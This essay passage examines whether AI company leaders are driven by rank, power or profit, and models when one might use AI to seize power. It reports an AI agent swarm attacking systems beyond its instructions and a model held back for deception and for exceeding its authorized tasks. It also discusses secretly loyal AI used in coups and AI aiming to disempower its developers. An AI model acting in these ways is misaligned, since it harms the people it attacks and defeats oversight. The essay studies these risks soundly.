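The economist Tyler Cowen (2026), in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, thinks outsiders should watch how much companies spend on computing power, because computing power costs real money. He observed in September 2026 that the race to invest in it was intensifying despite talk of a pause. Spending is a good way to check whether companies are really slowing down, but it is less useful for finding out why they aren't, since leaders need chips to win whatever their motive.

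### Who gets the credit

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, the proof came from an unreleased model more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released a few days earlier.

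Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reported the dispute that followed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says the prompts Buckmaster had given its coding tool in the previous two months could not have influenced its model. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own heavily AI-assisted proof, which needs no outside force, as the mathematician Terence Tao described on his blog.

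The prize money is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so both sides must care about something else. Mathematicians have long cared about who proved a theorem first. OpenAI also had commercial reasons, because a famous result attracts customers and researchers. Even if it didn't care about credit, it had to answer the point about the prompts, because few businesses would use a coding tool if they thought its maker might exploit their unpublished work. The accounts don't show what part Altman or Amodei played, so the dispute is better evidence about the companies than about their leaders.

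There is more personal evidence about Dario Amodei, who was research director at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic and became its chief executive. According to a Wall Street Journal investigation, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished in 2026, Amodei felt that OpenAI didn't properly recognize his contributions and told people that Altman underplayed his role. The investigation drew on interviews with current and former employees of both companies and people close to their leaders. In 2018, Amodei was angry to learn that Altman and Brockman were going to meet Barack Obama and hadn't told him. He was also annoyed that Brockman discussed OpenAI's charter on a podcast, although Amodei had contributed more to it.

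When Amodei asked for a promotion in 2019, Altman told the board by email that Amodei would get the same PR treatment as Brockman and Sutskever. People seldom put an agreement about publicity in writing unless at least one of them cares about it. But Amodei also wanted other things. Before he left in late 2020, he said he would stay only if he reported directly to the board, which would have given him more autonomy and power. He also wrote a long memo arguing that an AI company should be 75% devoted to the public good and 25% to the market. Many of the people interviewed presumably had a side in the quarrel, and it is easy to criticize a rival for demanding recognition.

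### A promise to help a rival

In April 2018, OpenAI published the charter for which Amodei felt Brockman had taken too much credit. It commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project will succeed within two years.

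This is almost exactly the earlier test case of a like-minded rival winning first, so a leader who wanted rank or power would look for reasons not to keep the promise. Such reasons would be easy to find, because under the charter OpenAI itself decides whether the other project is close enough, careful enough and committed to the right values.

Nobody at OpenAI seems to have publicly been reported as invoking the promise, even though Anthropic was a plausible candidate by September 2026. Dave Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race, and Axios reported that OpenAI's own leaders were openly talking about the arrival of AGI. Altman could honestly believe that Anthropic's values were wrong or that OpenAI was still closer. Investors who had put billions into OpenAI would also have objected to handing its work to a competitor.

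Altman and Amodei's feelings about each other make such help even less likely. To Vima reports that Amodei compared the lawsuit between Altman and Musk to a fight between Hitler and Stalin, and called OpenAI "mendacious" in a message to colleagues. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the Indian prime minister and the other tech leaders joined hands and raised them above their heads, while Amodei and Altman awkwardly touched elbows. *The Clause That Can't Fire* (Herbst, 2026) argues that the companies race because their leaders fear one another, and that each leader thinks "he's the safe pair of hands". If so, none of them will ever consider a rival worth assisting.

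In November 2023, the OpenAI board that had just fired Altman approached Amodei about merging the company with Anthropic and taking over as chief executive. Reuters reported at the time that he declined both. A leader who cared only about rank would have been tempted by the top job at the best-known AI company. Even such a leader might have refused, though, because most of OpenAI's employees were threatening to leave.

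### Amodei's call for a slower race

In September 2026, Amodei asked the whole industry to improve its models more slowly (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). One reason was that AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

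He proposed three steps. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with the same kind of access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Third, the governments of those countries would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately but did not commit to slowing down alone.

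Amodei's call is evidence against a pure wish for rank, because Anthropic could lose first place as a result. Cory Doctorow (2026), in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, put the best downloadable Chinese models only four months behind the leading American ones. If the American companies halved their speed and the Chinese companies did not, the Chinese would catch up in eight months. Amodei hoped to avoid this by bringing in other governments, but he admitted that some of his steps might be much harder to achieve than others.

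Among the companies that did slow down, however, the leader would stay ahead. If Anthropic were three months ahead and everyone moved at half speed, its rivals would need six months to reach its current position. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but matters less to him than his commercial ambitions. He argues that all of the proposals would benefit Anthropic and that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the company's stock market listing, which went ahead two months later.

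Karpf also doubts that the first step would be much of a sacrifice for Anthropic. Bank supervisors have influence because the government requires banks to admit them. Evaluators whom a company invites lack that backing, and if they earn a fifth as much as the employees they work beside, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company. But even evaluators who can't force a company to do anything could let rivals see each other's progress, which helps sustain a slower pace in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

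Altman and Musk backed the plan, and Hassabis did so more cautiously, according to Ben Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*. A leader who is behind and wants to be first should oppose a plan that would keep everyone in the same order, so their support would be better evidence against a wish for rank than the call itself if the plan had been likely to happen. It was unlikely, so supporting it risked little. Four days before Amodei's essay appeared, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said, "We can't pause". Goertzel thinks the call was bound to fail and that Amodei could have known it.

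OpenAI had also acted differently from Altman's stated support for outside evaluators when outside checks were a real possibility. Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted by Axios, pointed out that the company had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory third-party audits in several states, including Massachusetts. A company can oppose a particular bill and still want evaluators in general, but lobbying is probably better evidence of what it wants than a statement of support, because lobbying costs money.

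None of these leaders offered to slow down alone, but this doesn't show that they care about rank. Each company is "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down by itself, according to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies had signed by July 2026. It asks the US government to help develop ways of slowing the whole field. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

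### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI then gave up something more concrete than Amodei had, a model release. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, that the company had dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorized tasks. Axios reported that OpenAI had also paused parts of its work on frontier models after the attack on Hugging Face.

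A desire for rank alone does not easily explain why OpenAI held back a finished model in a close race. Its rivals had not agreed to do the same, so it risked losing customers and attention to them. If Altman had cared only about being first, he could have released the model and promised to fix it later.

A sceptic would say that OpenAI lost little by shelving the model. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month, and OpenAI released another successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the delay was a few weeks at most. An AI agent that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product. After the Hugging Face attack, a second incident might have frightened away business customers or persuaded politicians to pass the laws OpenAI had opposed, so a leader who wanted to be first in 2028 could sensibly have shelved the model. It isn't publicly known whether Altman made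 the decision himself or gave way to his safety staff.

The decision would have been stronger evidence if OpenAI had not had a replacement nearly ready, or if the faults had endangered outsiders without being visible to customers. A company has a commercial reason to fix faults its customers can see.

### Feuds, conviction or profit

People who have followed these events closely disagree about what drives the leaders. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist for The New York Times, based his account of the race, *The AGI Chronicles* (2026), on more than 150 interviews with insiders at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Cowen, who read the book before publication, describes its main theme as the intense rivalry between Amodei, Altman and Musk, each of whom believes the others can't be trusted with very powerful AI. *In 'The AGI Chronicles,' Kevin Roose details the feuds* (2026), from the radio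 program Here & Now, also presents these feuds as driving the race. Tech executives have fought over the danger of rogue AI for a decade or more, according to NPR's *Kevin Roose on the quasi-religious pursuit of artificial general intelligence* (2026).

Jim VandeHei (2026), in *How to think about the AI gods*, summarizes what Roose has written and said about three of the leaders. Amodei used to give every new employee a history of the atomic bomb, and has compared himself to Leo Szilard, the physicist who helped persuade the United States to build the bomb before Nazi Germany could and later tried to restrain its use. VandeHei can't tell whether the reckless people Amodei wants to beat are in China or at OpenAI. In this account, Altman wants to be biggest and fastest, but even many former colleagues don't know what his purpose is. Hassabis is described as a scientist in a race he didn't want,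 "scrambling to recapture his magic and glory".

Of the three portraits, the one of Hassabis comes closest to describing a wish for recognition. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, about as much recognition as a scientist can get. If he is still chasing glory, even great status may not be enough for some people. But the portrait is VandeHei's wording of Roose's view, and Hassabis might describe himself quite differently.

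Personal feuds explain the refusal to cooperate, the insults and the elbows in New Delhi, but they explain the spending much less well. Zuckerberg and Pichai have committed enormous sums without being central to the quarrels among OpenAI's former colleagues, and Chinese companies would presumably keep going even if Altman and Amodei became friends. Feuds also make it harder to understand why Altman and Musk, who had faced each other in court that spring, both supported a plan by a man who loathed one of them. Some of the hostility may also result from the race, since people who compete for the same researchers, customers and investors can come to dislike each other without any earlier grievance.

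Cowen thinks the leaders want power, in the broad sense of being able to achieve their aims before anyone else. He believes they are sincere when they say the world would be better off if their own company won. He also thinks they worry even more about losing the race than about safety. On this view, a leader's selfish and altruistic motives both favor winning. This fits Musk's demand for votes, the continued spending on chips, and Amodei's plan, which would slow everyone down while leaving Anthropic ahead.

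Cowen's explanation fits the quarrels over credit less well. A person who wants only to achieve things shouldn't mind who talks about the charter on a podcast, or insist on the same PR treatment as two colleagues. Publicity can be a source of power, but Cowen's definition is so broad that it could cover almost any behavior. He writes that the leaders are competing for "position and preeminence" and that he sees "a lot of ego", yet he doesn't treat preeminence as something they might want for its own sake.

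The leaders' own employees have also made the belief harder to defend. Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that no company had solved alignment well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for superintelligence. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. A leader who takes such warnings seriously can still think a rival would be worse. But if the danger is nearly as great whoever wins, leaders have much more reason to slow down together than to try to win.

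Doctorow, a writer and technology critic, offers a less flattering explanation of the slowdown calls. He argues that because customers can easily switch chatbots, a company that has just spent billions on a model has to start on the next one before it can earn the money back. Only an agreement to stop competing would end this cycle, but antitrust law forbids one, and Chinese companies would take advantage of it. He suggests that fear of superintelligence could persuade the government to allow the agreement and provide protection from China. Brian Merchant (2026), in *The AI extinction narrative is winning out*, similarly argues that talk of extinction leaves Anthropic and OpenAI "poised for maximal profit".

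Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination between companies in his plan would be legally difficult and would need government support. This fits the account well, but an honest plan to slow the race would need the same support, because the law makes no exception for competitors with good intentions.

Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had AI companies. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Herbst cites Vishal Maini, a former Google DeepMind employee, who said that when he joined, the company did not allow staff to mention extinction in public. Such a rule would make little sense if talk of extinction helped sales.

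These replies show that the fear is probably real, but not that it determines what the companies do. Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere and still expects him to revise his proposals whenever they hinder Anthropic.

Profit also doesn't explain the leaders' personal choices well, such as Altman's decision to take no shares and the Anthropic founders' pledge to give most of theirs away. But their companies still need profits. A leader who lets revenue collapse will soon be unable to pay for chips and researchers, and will lose any chance of being first, deciding how people use AI or making it safe. So a company can behave just as Doctorow describes even if the person running it doesn't care about money.

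The three accounts lead to different predictions about what would happen if the US government allowed the companies to agree on a speed limit. Doctorow would expect them to sign quickly, since it would end a ruinous competition. If personal distrust is the main obstacle, the leaders would argue at length about inspections, but strict enough inspections could eventually satisfy them. Cowen would expect each leader to want terms that kept his own company in front. Leaders who wanted first place for its own sake would want the same terms, however strict the inspections were.

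## Whether a leader who wants rank would gain by seizing power

A company leader who already has more money than they could use has little reason to risk prison or death for more. If AI company leaders wanted only money, this would make it somewhat less likely that one of them would use AI to take control of a country or the world. It may do much less to deter a leader who wants to be first. How much less depends on how much worse that leader considers second place than first, and on whether force can bring the kind of standing they want.

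### The reassuring argument

The argument is that leaders of successful AI companies will be immensely rich whatever happens, that more wealth would add very little to their lives, and that they would lose everything if they tried to seize power and failed. So an attempt would be irrational unless it was almost certain to succeed.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and his co-authors worked out much of the reasoning for other purposes. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lists reasons why someone with a decisive advantage over everyone else might still not take over the world. One is that their utility function may be bounded, meaning it has a ceiling, like the steeper formula described earlier. Someone close to the ceiling would gain almost nothing by ruling the world but could still lose everything in the attempt.

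People may also reach a point where they have enough power. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2016) suggests that most people would much rather be certain of power over one life, their own, than take a 10% chance of power over ten people's lives and a 90% chance of power over none. Both options give power over one life on average, so people who prefer the certain one value power over each additional life less than the one before. On this view, most people want autonomy more than power. But the head of a leading AI company is not a typical person, so the claim may not apply to them.

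*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) describes the extreme case of a digital mind designed to have preferences that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a preference that at least fourteen stars exist. A mind that wanted nothing else would gain nothing from conquest. A billionaire's wants as a consumer are more demanding, but they still cost very little compared with the billionaire's fortune.

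Shulman (2010) argued in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* that whether a powerful AI system attacks humanity depends mainly on how much it expects to get from cooperation compared with conflict. The same comparison applies to people, so a leader with better lawful prospects has to be surer of success before risking them on a coup.

### Riches that depend on the winner

Leaders who lose the race will stay rich only if someone still protects their property afterward. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that the first project to build superintelligence might be able to automate nearly the whole economy, disarm every other military without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a rival system. The article calls this speculative. If it is right, the runner-up would keep a fortune only as long as the winner allowed it, so even a leader who cared nothing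 for rank could be very afraid of coming second.

Bostrom and his co-authors describe a milder risk. Advanced AI could reshuffle wealth rankings so thoroughly that an upstart who made one lucky bet would overtake even the richest and most careful investors. Those investors would probably still be rich, so this should worry only people who care about their rank.

The premise that a failed plotter loses everything fits past plotters, who needed help from soldiers and officials, any of whom could betray the plot. *Superintelligence* adds that a smaller group of insiders might overthrow the conspirators. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* argues that AI could weaken these obstacles, because a workforce of AI systems could be loyal to a single person, and such loyalties could be hard to detect. It lists leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials among the people most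 likely to stage a coup.

80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* describes one route to seizing power in which businesses, the military and the government all come to use a developer's AI systems, which remain secretly loyal to people inside the company. If such a plan failed before anyone noticed it, the person behind it could go on running the company.

A leader who used AI to seize power could also lose that power to the AI, if the AI has aims of its own. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *AI-enabled coups* points out that anyone who uses AI to take over has to trust it with the job and can't easily use other people to keep it under control. A leader who believed this would have a strong reason to hold back, however they felt about coming second.

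Even a takeover that is likely to succeed would do some harm. After the Second World War, the United States alone had nuclear weapons and could perhaps have used them to dominate the world. *Superintelligence* uses this case to show that the moral, economic, political and human harm from a takeover can be too great. But if AI made a bloodless takeover possible, the human harm would look much smaller to the person considering it.

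### What second place costs

A leader whose life wouldn't improve with more wealth may still mind coming second. Shulman and Bostrom call pleasure from relative status or from power over others "structurally scarce", and the research reviewed earlier found that people want more status than others have. Gaining another $100 billion doesn't move a leader ahead of rivals who gain the same amount. Seizing power could put the leader first and could also permanently prevent anyone else from taking that place.

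Wealth may even make it easier to concentrate on rank. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* discusses whether developers should satisfy AI systems' easily met preferences to make the systems more helpful. One drawback is that a system that also wants to disempower its developers could then focus entirely on that. A leader who no longer has to think about money can likewise focus entirely on competing for rank.

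A simple example shows how strongly a leader would have to want rank for seizing power to be the better gamble. Suppose the leader values first place at 1, second place at 1 − k, and ruin at 0, where ruin means prison or death after a failed seizure. The share of value lost by coming second is then k. Lawful competition gives an even chance of first or second place, so it is worth 1 − k/2 on average. A successful seizure brings first place, so seizing power is the better gamble only if its chance of success is higher than 1 − k/2.

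If k is 0.2, competing is worth 0.9, so the leader gains by seizing power only if the chance of success is above 90%. If k is 0.8, competing is worth 0.6, and the chance has to be above only 60%. The reassuring argument is in effect that k is close to zero, because second place in AI is almost as good as first for someone who wants only money. If k is 0.01, the chance of success would have to be above 99.5%.

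Sole power may also be worth more to the leader than an ordinary first place, either for its own sake or because it is permanent. If it is worth 1.5 instead of 1, all the thresholds fall by a third. The table shows the lowest chance of success at which seizing power would tempt a leader, for different chances of winning lawfully.

| Leader | 90% chance of winning lawfully | 50% chance | 10% chance |
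|---|---|---|---|
| Minds second place a little (k = 0.2) | 98% | 90% | 82% |
| Minds second place a lot (k = 0.8) | 92% | 60% | 28% |
| Minds it a lot and values sole power at 1.5 | 61% | 40% | 19% |

A leader who is behind their rivals has less to lose, so a lower chance of success is enough to tempt them to seize power. A leader who is certain to be first anyway would gain no rank by seizing power, so they would be tempted only if they also valued sole power.

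However, the leaders most tempted to seize power are usually the least able to, since a company that is far behind has weaker AI. The greatest danger may come from a leader who is ahead today but expects to lose the lead. Suppose this leader puts the chance of finishing first at 30%. With k at 0.8, competing is worth only 0.44, so a 50% chance of successfully seizing power would be tempting, and the opportunity might be gone within months. A board about to fire its chief executive, or a government about to take over the company, could create the same pressure to act now.

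Secrecy lowers the thresholds too. If half of all failed attempts went unnoticed and the leader could then keep competing, a leader with an even chance of winning and a k of 0.8 would need a 43% chance of success instead of 60%. With a k of 0.2, the threshold would fall from 90% to 82%.

A k of 0.8 is extraordinarily high, though. A leader with that k who was sure of second place, and the money and fame that come with it, would accept up to an 80% risk of prison or death for the chance to be first. Even a k of 0.2 means accepting a risk of up to 20%. The German fighter pilots' risk of loss was roughly four percentage points higher in months when a former comrade received public honours. That is a lot to risk for a little more standing, but it is far below 80%, and those men were already at war.

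So the objection shows that wealth alone can't rule out a coup, and that the danger depends heavily on how likely an attempt is to succeed. It doesn't show that a typical ambitious leader would attempt one. If AI made success 95% certain, even a leader with a k of 0.2 and a 50% chance of winning without a coup would be tempted. The calculation leaves out conscience, which probably stops most people well before they compare probabilities.

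### Whether anyone can take esteem by force

The example assumes that first place is worth as much to a leader who takes it by force as to one who wins it. There is an old argument that it is worth far less. In *The Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel imagined two people who fight because each wants the other's recognition. One of them prefers submission to death and becomes the other's servant. The master now has the servant's recognition, but it is worth little to him because he doesn't regard the servant as an equal.

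The economist Geoffrey Brennan and the philosopher Philip Pettit argue in *The Hidden Economy of Esteem* (2000) that esteem is a judgement people form involuntarily from what they see, so neither force nor money can secure it. People can decide to applaud, but they can't decide to admire. A dictator can therefore make a crowd cheer and still not know what anyone in it thinks of him. Similarly, someone who offers admiration in return for a favour can give only flattering words. Brennan and Pettit's later book, *The Economy of Esteem*, calls esteem an untradable commodity.

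Seeking esteem can also be self-defeating. Brennan and Pettit quote the philosopher Jon Elster's rule that "nothing is so unimpressive as behaviour designed to impress". They think people can still compete for esteem, because hardly anyone acts only to impress. But a leader who staged a coup to win esteem would find it difficult to hide that motive.

If first place is worth only half as much when seized as when won lawfully, many leaders would no longer be tempted to seize power. Suppose winning lawfully is worth 1, losing lawfully is worth 0.2 (k = 0.8), and a failed seizure is worth 0. For a leader with an even chance of winning, competing is then worth 0.6 on average, while a seizure certain to succeed is worth only 0.5. But a leader with just a 10% chance of winning would still attempt a seizure if it had a better than 56% chance of success. The argument is therefore weaker for leaders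 who are less likely to win.

It also depends on what the leader wants to be first at. In *The End of History and the Last Man* (1992), the American political scientist Francis Fukuyama wrote that a physicist would rather have the recognition of the best physicists than of a news magazine. A leader who wants scientists to regard them as the greatest of their generation would gain nothing by taking over a government. One who wants to be the most important person alive might gain a great deal. Even pre-eminence requires only that others recognise who is first, not that they respect or approve of that person, and everyone would know who ruled them.

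Admiration is involuntary, so people can't withhold it at will. Many people have admired Alexander the Great and Napoleon despite the enormous number of deaths they caused. Someone who took over the world without violence might impress even those who hated them for it.

AI might also let a ruler manufacture esteem. Bostrom and his co-authors discuss a "super-persuader", an AI system skilled enough at argument to talk almost anyone into anything. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions* cites a British government study in which AI models were already more persuasive than expert canvassers. If a ruler's AI controlled what people saw and heard, their admiration for the ruler could be sincere, but the ruler would know that the AI had produced it. Knowing this might make the admiration less satisfying, though perhaps not worthless. In Bottan and colleagues' experiments, participants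 were willing to give up part of their income to make others think they earned more, so people seem to value some recognition they know is undeserved.

Hegel's argument is weak reassurance, mainly because the master discovers only after he has won that winning disappoints him. A leader who would be disappointed by power is just as dangerous as one who would enjoy it, unless the leader foresees the disappointment.

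### Power without respect

A ruler who had power but no respect might also treat people worse. Fast, Halevy and Galinsky (2012), in *The destructive nature of power without status*, told 213 students that they were working with a partner they would never meet. Some students got the role of "Idea Producer" and read that other students admired it, while the rest got "Worker" and read that other students looked down on it.

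All the students then chose from a list of ten tasks what their partner would have to do to enter a $50 prize draw. Five of the tasks were demeaning, such as barking like a dog or saying "I am filthy" five times. In the high-power version, the partner could do nothing in return, while in the low-power version, the partner could remove the student from the draw.

Students with power but a despised role chose an average of 1.12 demeaning tasks, compared with 0.67 for those with power and an admired role. Among students with little power, status made no significant difference. Fast and colleagues think a lack of respect makes people want to demean others, and power frees them to do it.

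The difference is less than half a task, and one experiment with students in invented roles is weak evidence about dictators. However, *When the Bases of Social Hierarchy Collide* (Anicich, Fast and colleagues, 2016) reports a similar pattern in five more studies. In one, employees in roles with high power and low status had more conflict with coworkers than employees in any other kind of role. A summary by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2016) describes a "vicious cycle" in which people who mistreat others lose still more respect and become more resentful.

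If Hegel was right that force brings no esteem, these experiments suggest that a person who seized power would be unhappy about the lack of esteem and might mistreat others because of it. But the researchers assigned the power themselves, so the studies can't show whether people who lack respect are more likely to seize it.

### Other ways to be first

A leader who loses the AI race can still be first at something else. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that self-esteem rests on comparison, because people can't tell how well they do something without knowing how well others do it. He imagined a man in an isolated mountain village who can sink 15 out of 150 basketball shots, while everybody else there can sink only one out of 150. The man thinks he is very good until a professional player arrives. Nozick concluded that a society does best when people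 judge themselves on many different scales and disagree about which ones matter, because more of them can then think well of themselves.

In AI, then, the runner-up might take pride in having the safest model, the best science or the largest gifts to charity. Each of these makes second place more bearable and so lowers k. But if Forethought is right about what the first superintelligence could do, the winner might soon lead on every other measure too, from medicine to space travel.

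Winning in business might be enough for most ambitious people. Fukuyama distinguishes between isothymia, the desire for recognition as an equal, and megalothymia, the desire for recognition as superior. In 1992, he argued that liberal democracies need megalothymia, because there would be little art, science or enterprise without it, and that they stay stable by giving it harmless outlets, of which business was the most important. Like Schumpeter, he thought that for people as successful as Henry Ford or Andrew Carnegie, money was a token of ability and no longer a means of buying things.

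Business also keeps such people out of politics and the army. Fukuyama gave the example of Alcibiades, the Athenian politician whose ambition led his city into a disastrous invasion of Sicily, and suggested that Alcibiades might have done better to build the first steam engine or microprocessor.

A microprocessor company is a safe outlet for ambition because it gives its founder fame and money but no army. An AI company may be a less safe one. If Forethought is right, its founder could win the AI race lawfully and become too powerful for anyone else to stop. The founder could then keep power by refusing to hand it back, without staging a coup. The thresholds in the table would no longer apply, because there would be no attempt that could fail.

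A wish for esteem could make a leader more willing to give up power. George Washington owes much of his reputation to having given up command of the army and later the presidency. A leader who wanted admiration more than control might do the same, as long as there were still free people to admire the decision.

Fukuyama doubted that business would satisfy everyone. He wondered how long the most ambitious people would be content with symbolic victories, and thought that careers such as that of Donald Trump, then a property developer and later twice president, might not be enough for them. According to Quillette's *Last Man Standing* (2026), a review of his new memoir, Fukuyama writes that megalothymia, the desire to be recognized as superior, is necessary for any kind of human excellence but also drives "narcissists and tyrants". His theory offers no way to tell in advance which effect it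 will have on a particular founder.

### Redirecting the wish to be first

If some leaders care more about rank than money, governments and the public can try to change what earns rank. Bostrom suggested something like this when replying to a criticism of his proposal for developing AGI. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that companies develop AGI with shareholders from many countries, stronger corporate governance and a framework of government rules. According to *Open Global Investment*, a comparison and critique on LessWrong, Wei Dai objected that the model would reward company leaders and early investors for increasing the risk to humanity. Bostrom replied that moral praise and condemnation were better tools against this than punishing people financially after the fact.

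Praise and blame should work well on people for whom a $1 billion fine changes nothing. But Fast and colleagues' results are a reason to be careful with blame. If the public despised AI company leaders while the leaders' power kept growing, they would be in the same position as the students who chose the most demeaning tasks. Fast and colleagues suggest that respect, or a chance to advance, might reduce such behavior, although they didn't test this.

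Esteem can affect only what other people can see. In a talk reported in Duke Chronicle's *Brennan talks of esteem, not money* (2003), Brennan said that 40% of people washed their hands in a restroom when they were alone, and 80% when somebody else was present. Much of what matters in AI safety happens where nobody outside the company is watching. In *Corporations in the Economy of Esteem*, Pettit recommends that senior leaders make public commitments, and that companies hear from the people their decisions affect and publish their internal deliberations after a delay. Pettit admits that competition makes all of this difficult, and warns that good deeds done only for reputation count for little.

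Honours that didn't just go to whoever finished first would make second place more attractive. Suppose a highly respected prize for safety raised the value of second place from 0.2 to 0.5. For a leader with an even chance of winning, a seizure would then need a 75% chance of success to be worthwhile, instead of 60%. For a leader with a 10% chance of winning, the threshold would rise from 28% to 55%, so the prize would help most with the leaders who were most tempted. A prize for being the first to build AGI would do the opposite, because it would widen the gap between first and second place.

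The best support for this idea comes from the studies of state honours, in which executives seem to have kept more workers on to please the politicians who award them. But nobody has shown that a medal could appeal to a leader as much as the prospect of ruling a country.

A joint project could go further by letting several leaders share first place. Suppose shared credit is worth 0.7 to a leader with a k of 0.8. An even race is worth only 0.6 to them, so they should join. Once they are in the project, seizing power would tempt them only if they had at least a 70% chance of success. But a leader who is 90% sure of winning expects 0.92 from competing and will refuse to join. In this example, leaders join only if they put their own chance of winning below 62.5%. If every leader is overconfident enough to exceed that figure, none will join, even if an outsider could see that all would gain.

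The best time for such an agreement is therefore before anyone knows who will win. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn make a similar argument about money and power. While it is unclear who will build advanced AI, they argue, almost everyone would benefit from an arrangement that works like insurance and shares out some of the gains. Credit is harder to share than money. Under Bostrom's ownership plan, shareholders in many countries can split a company's profits, but this doesn't give its defeated rivals any part in the achievement. Scientists do share credit for large experiments, sometimes among thousands of authors, but they still care who gets the Nobel Prize.

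Merging the companies would also remove the rivals who now watch one another. Forethought lists exclusive access to powerful AI among the main risk factors for a coup, and a single project would give that access to whoever ran it. The project would be safer if several leaders each had the power to stop the others. Brockman and Sutskever asked Musk for something close to this in 2017, but the four founders negotiating over control of OpenAI could not agree on it even when the company was small.
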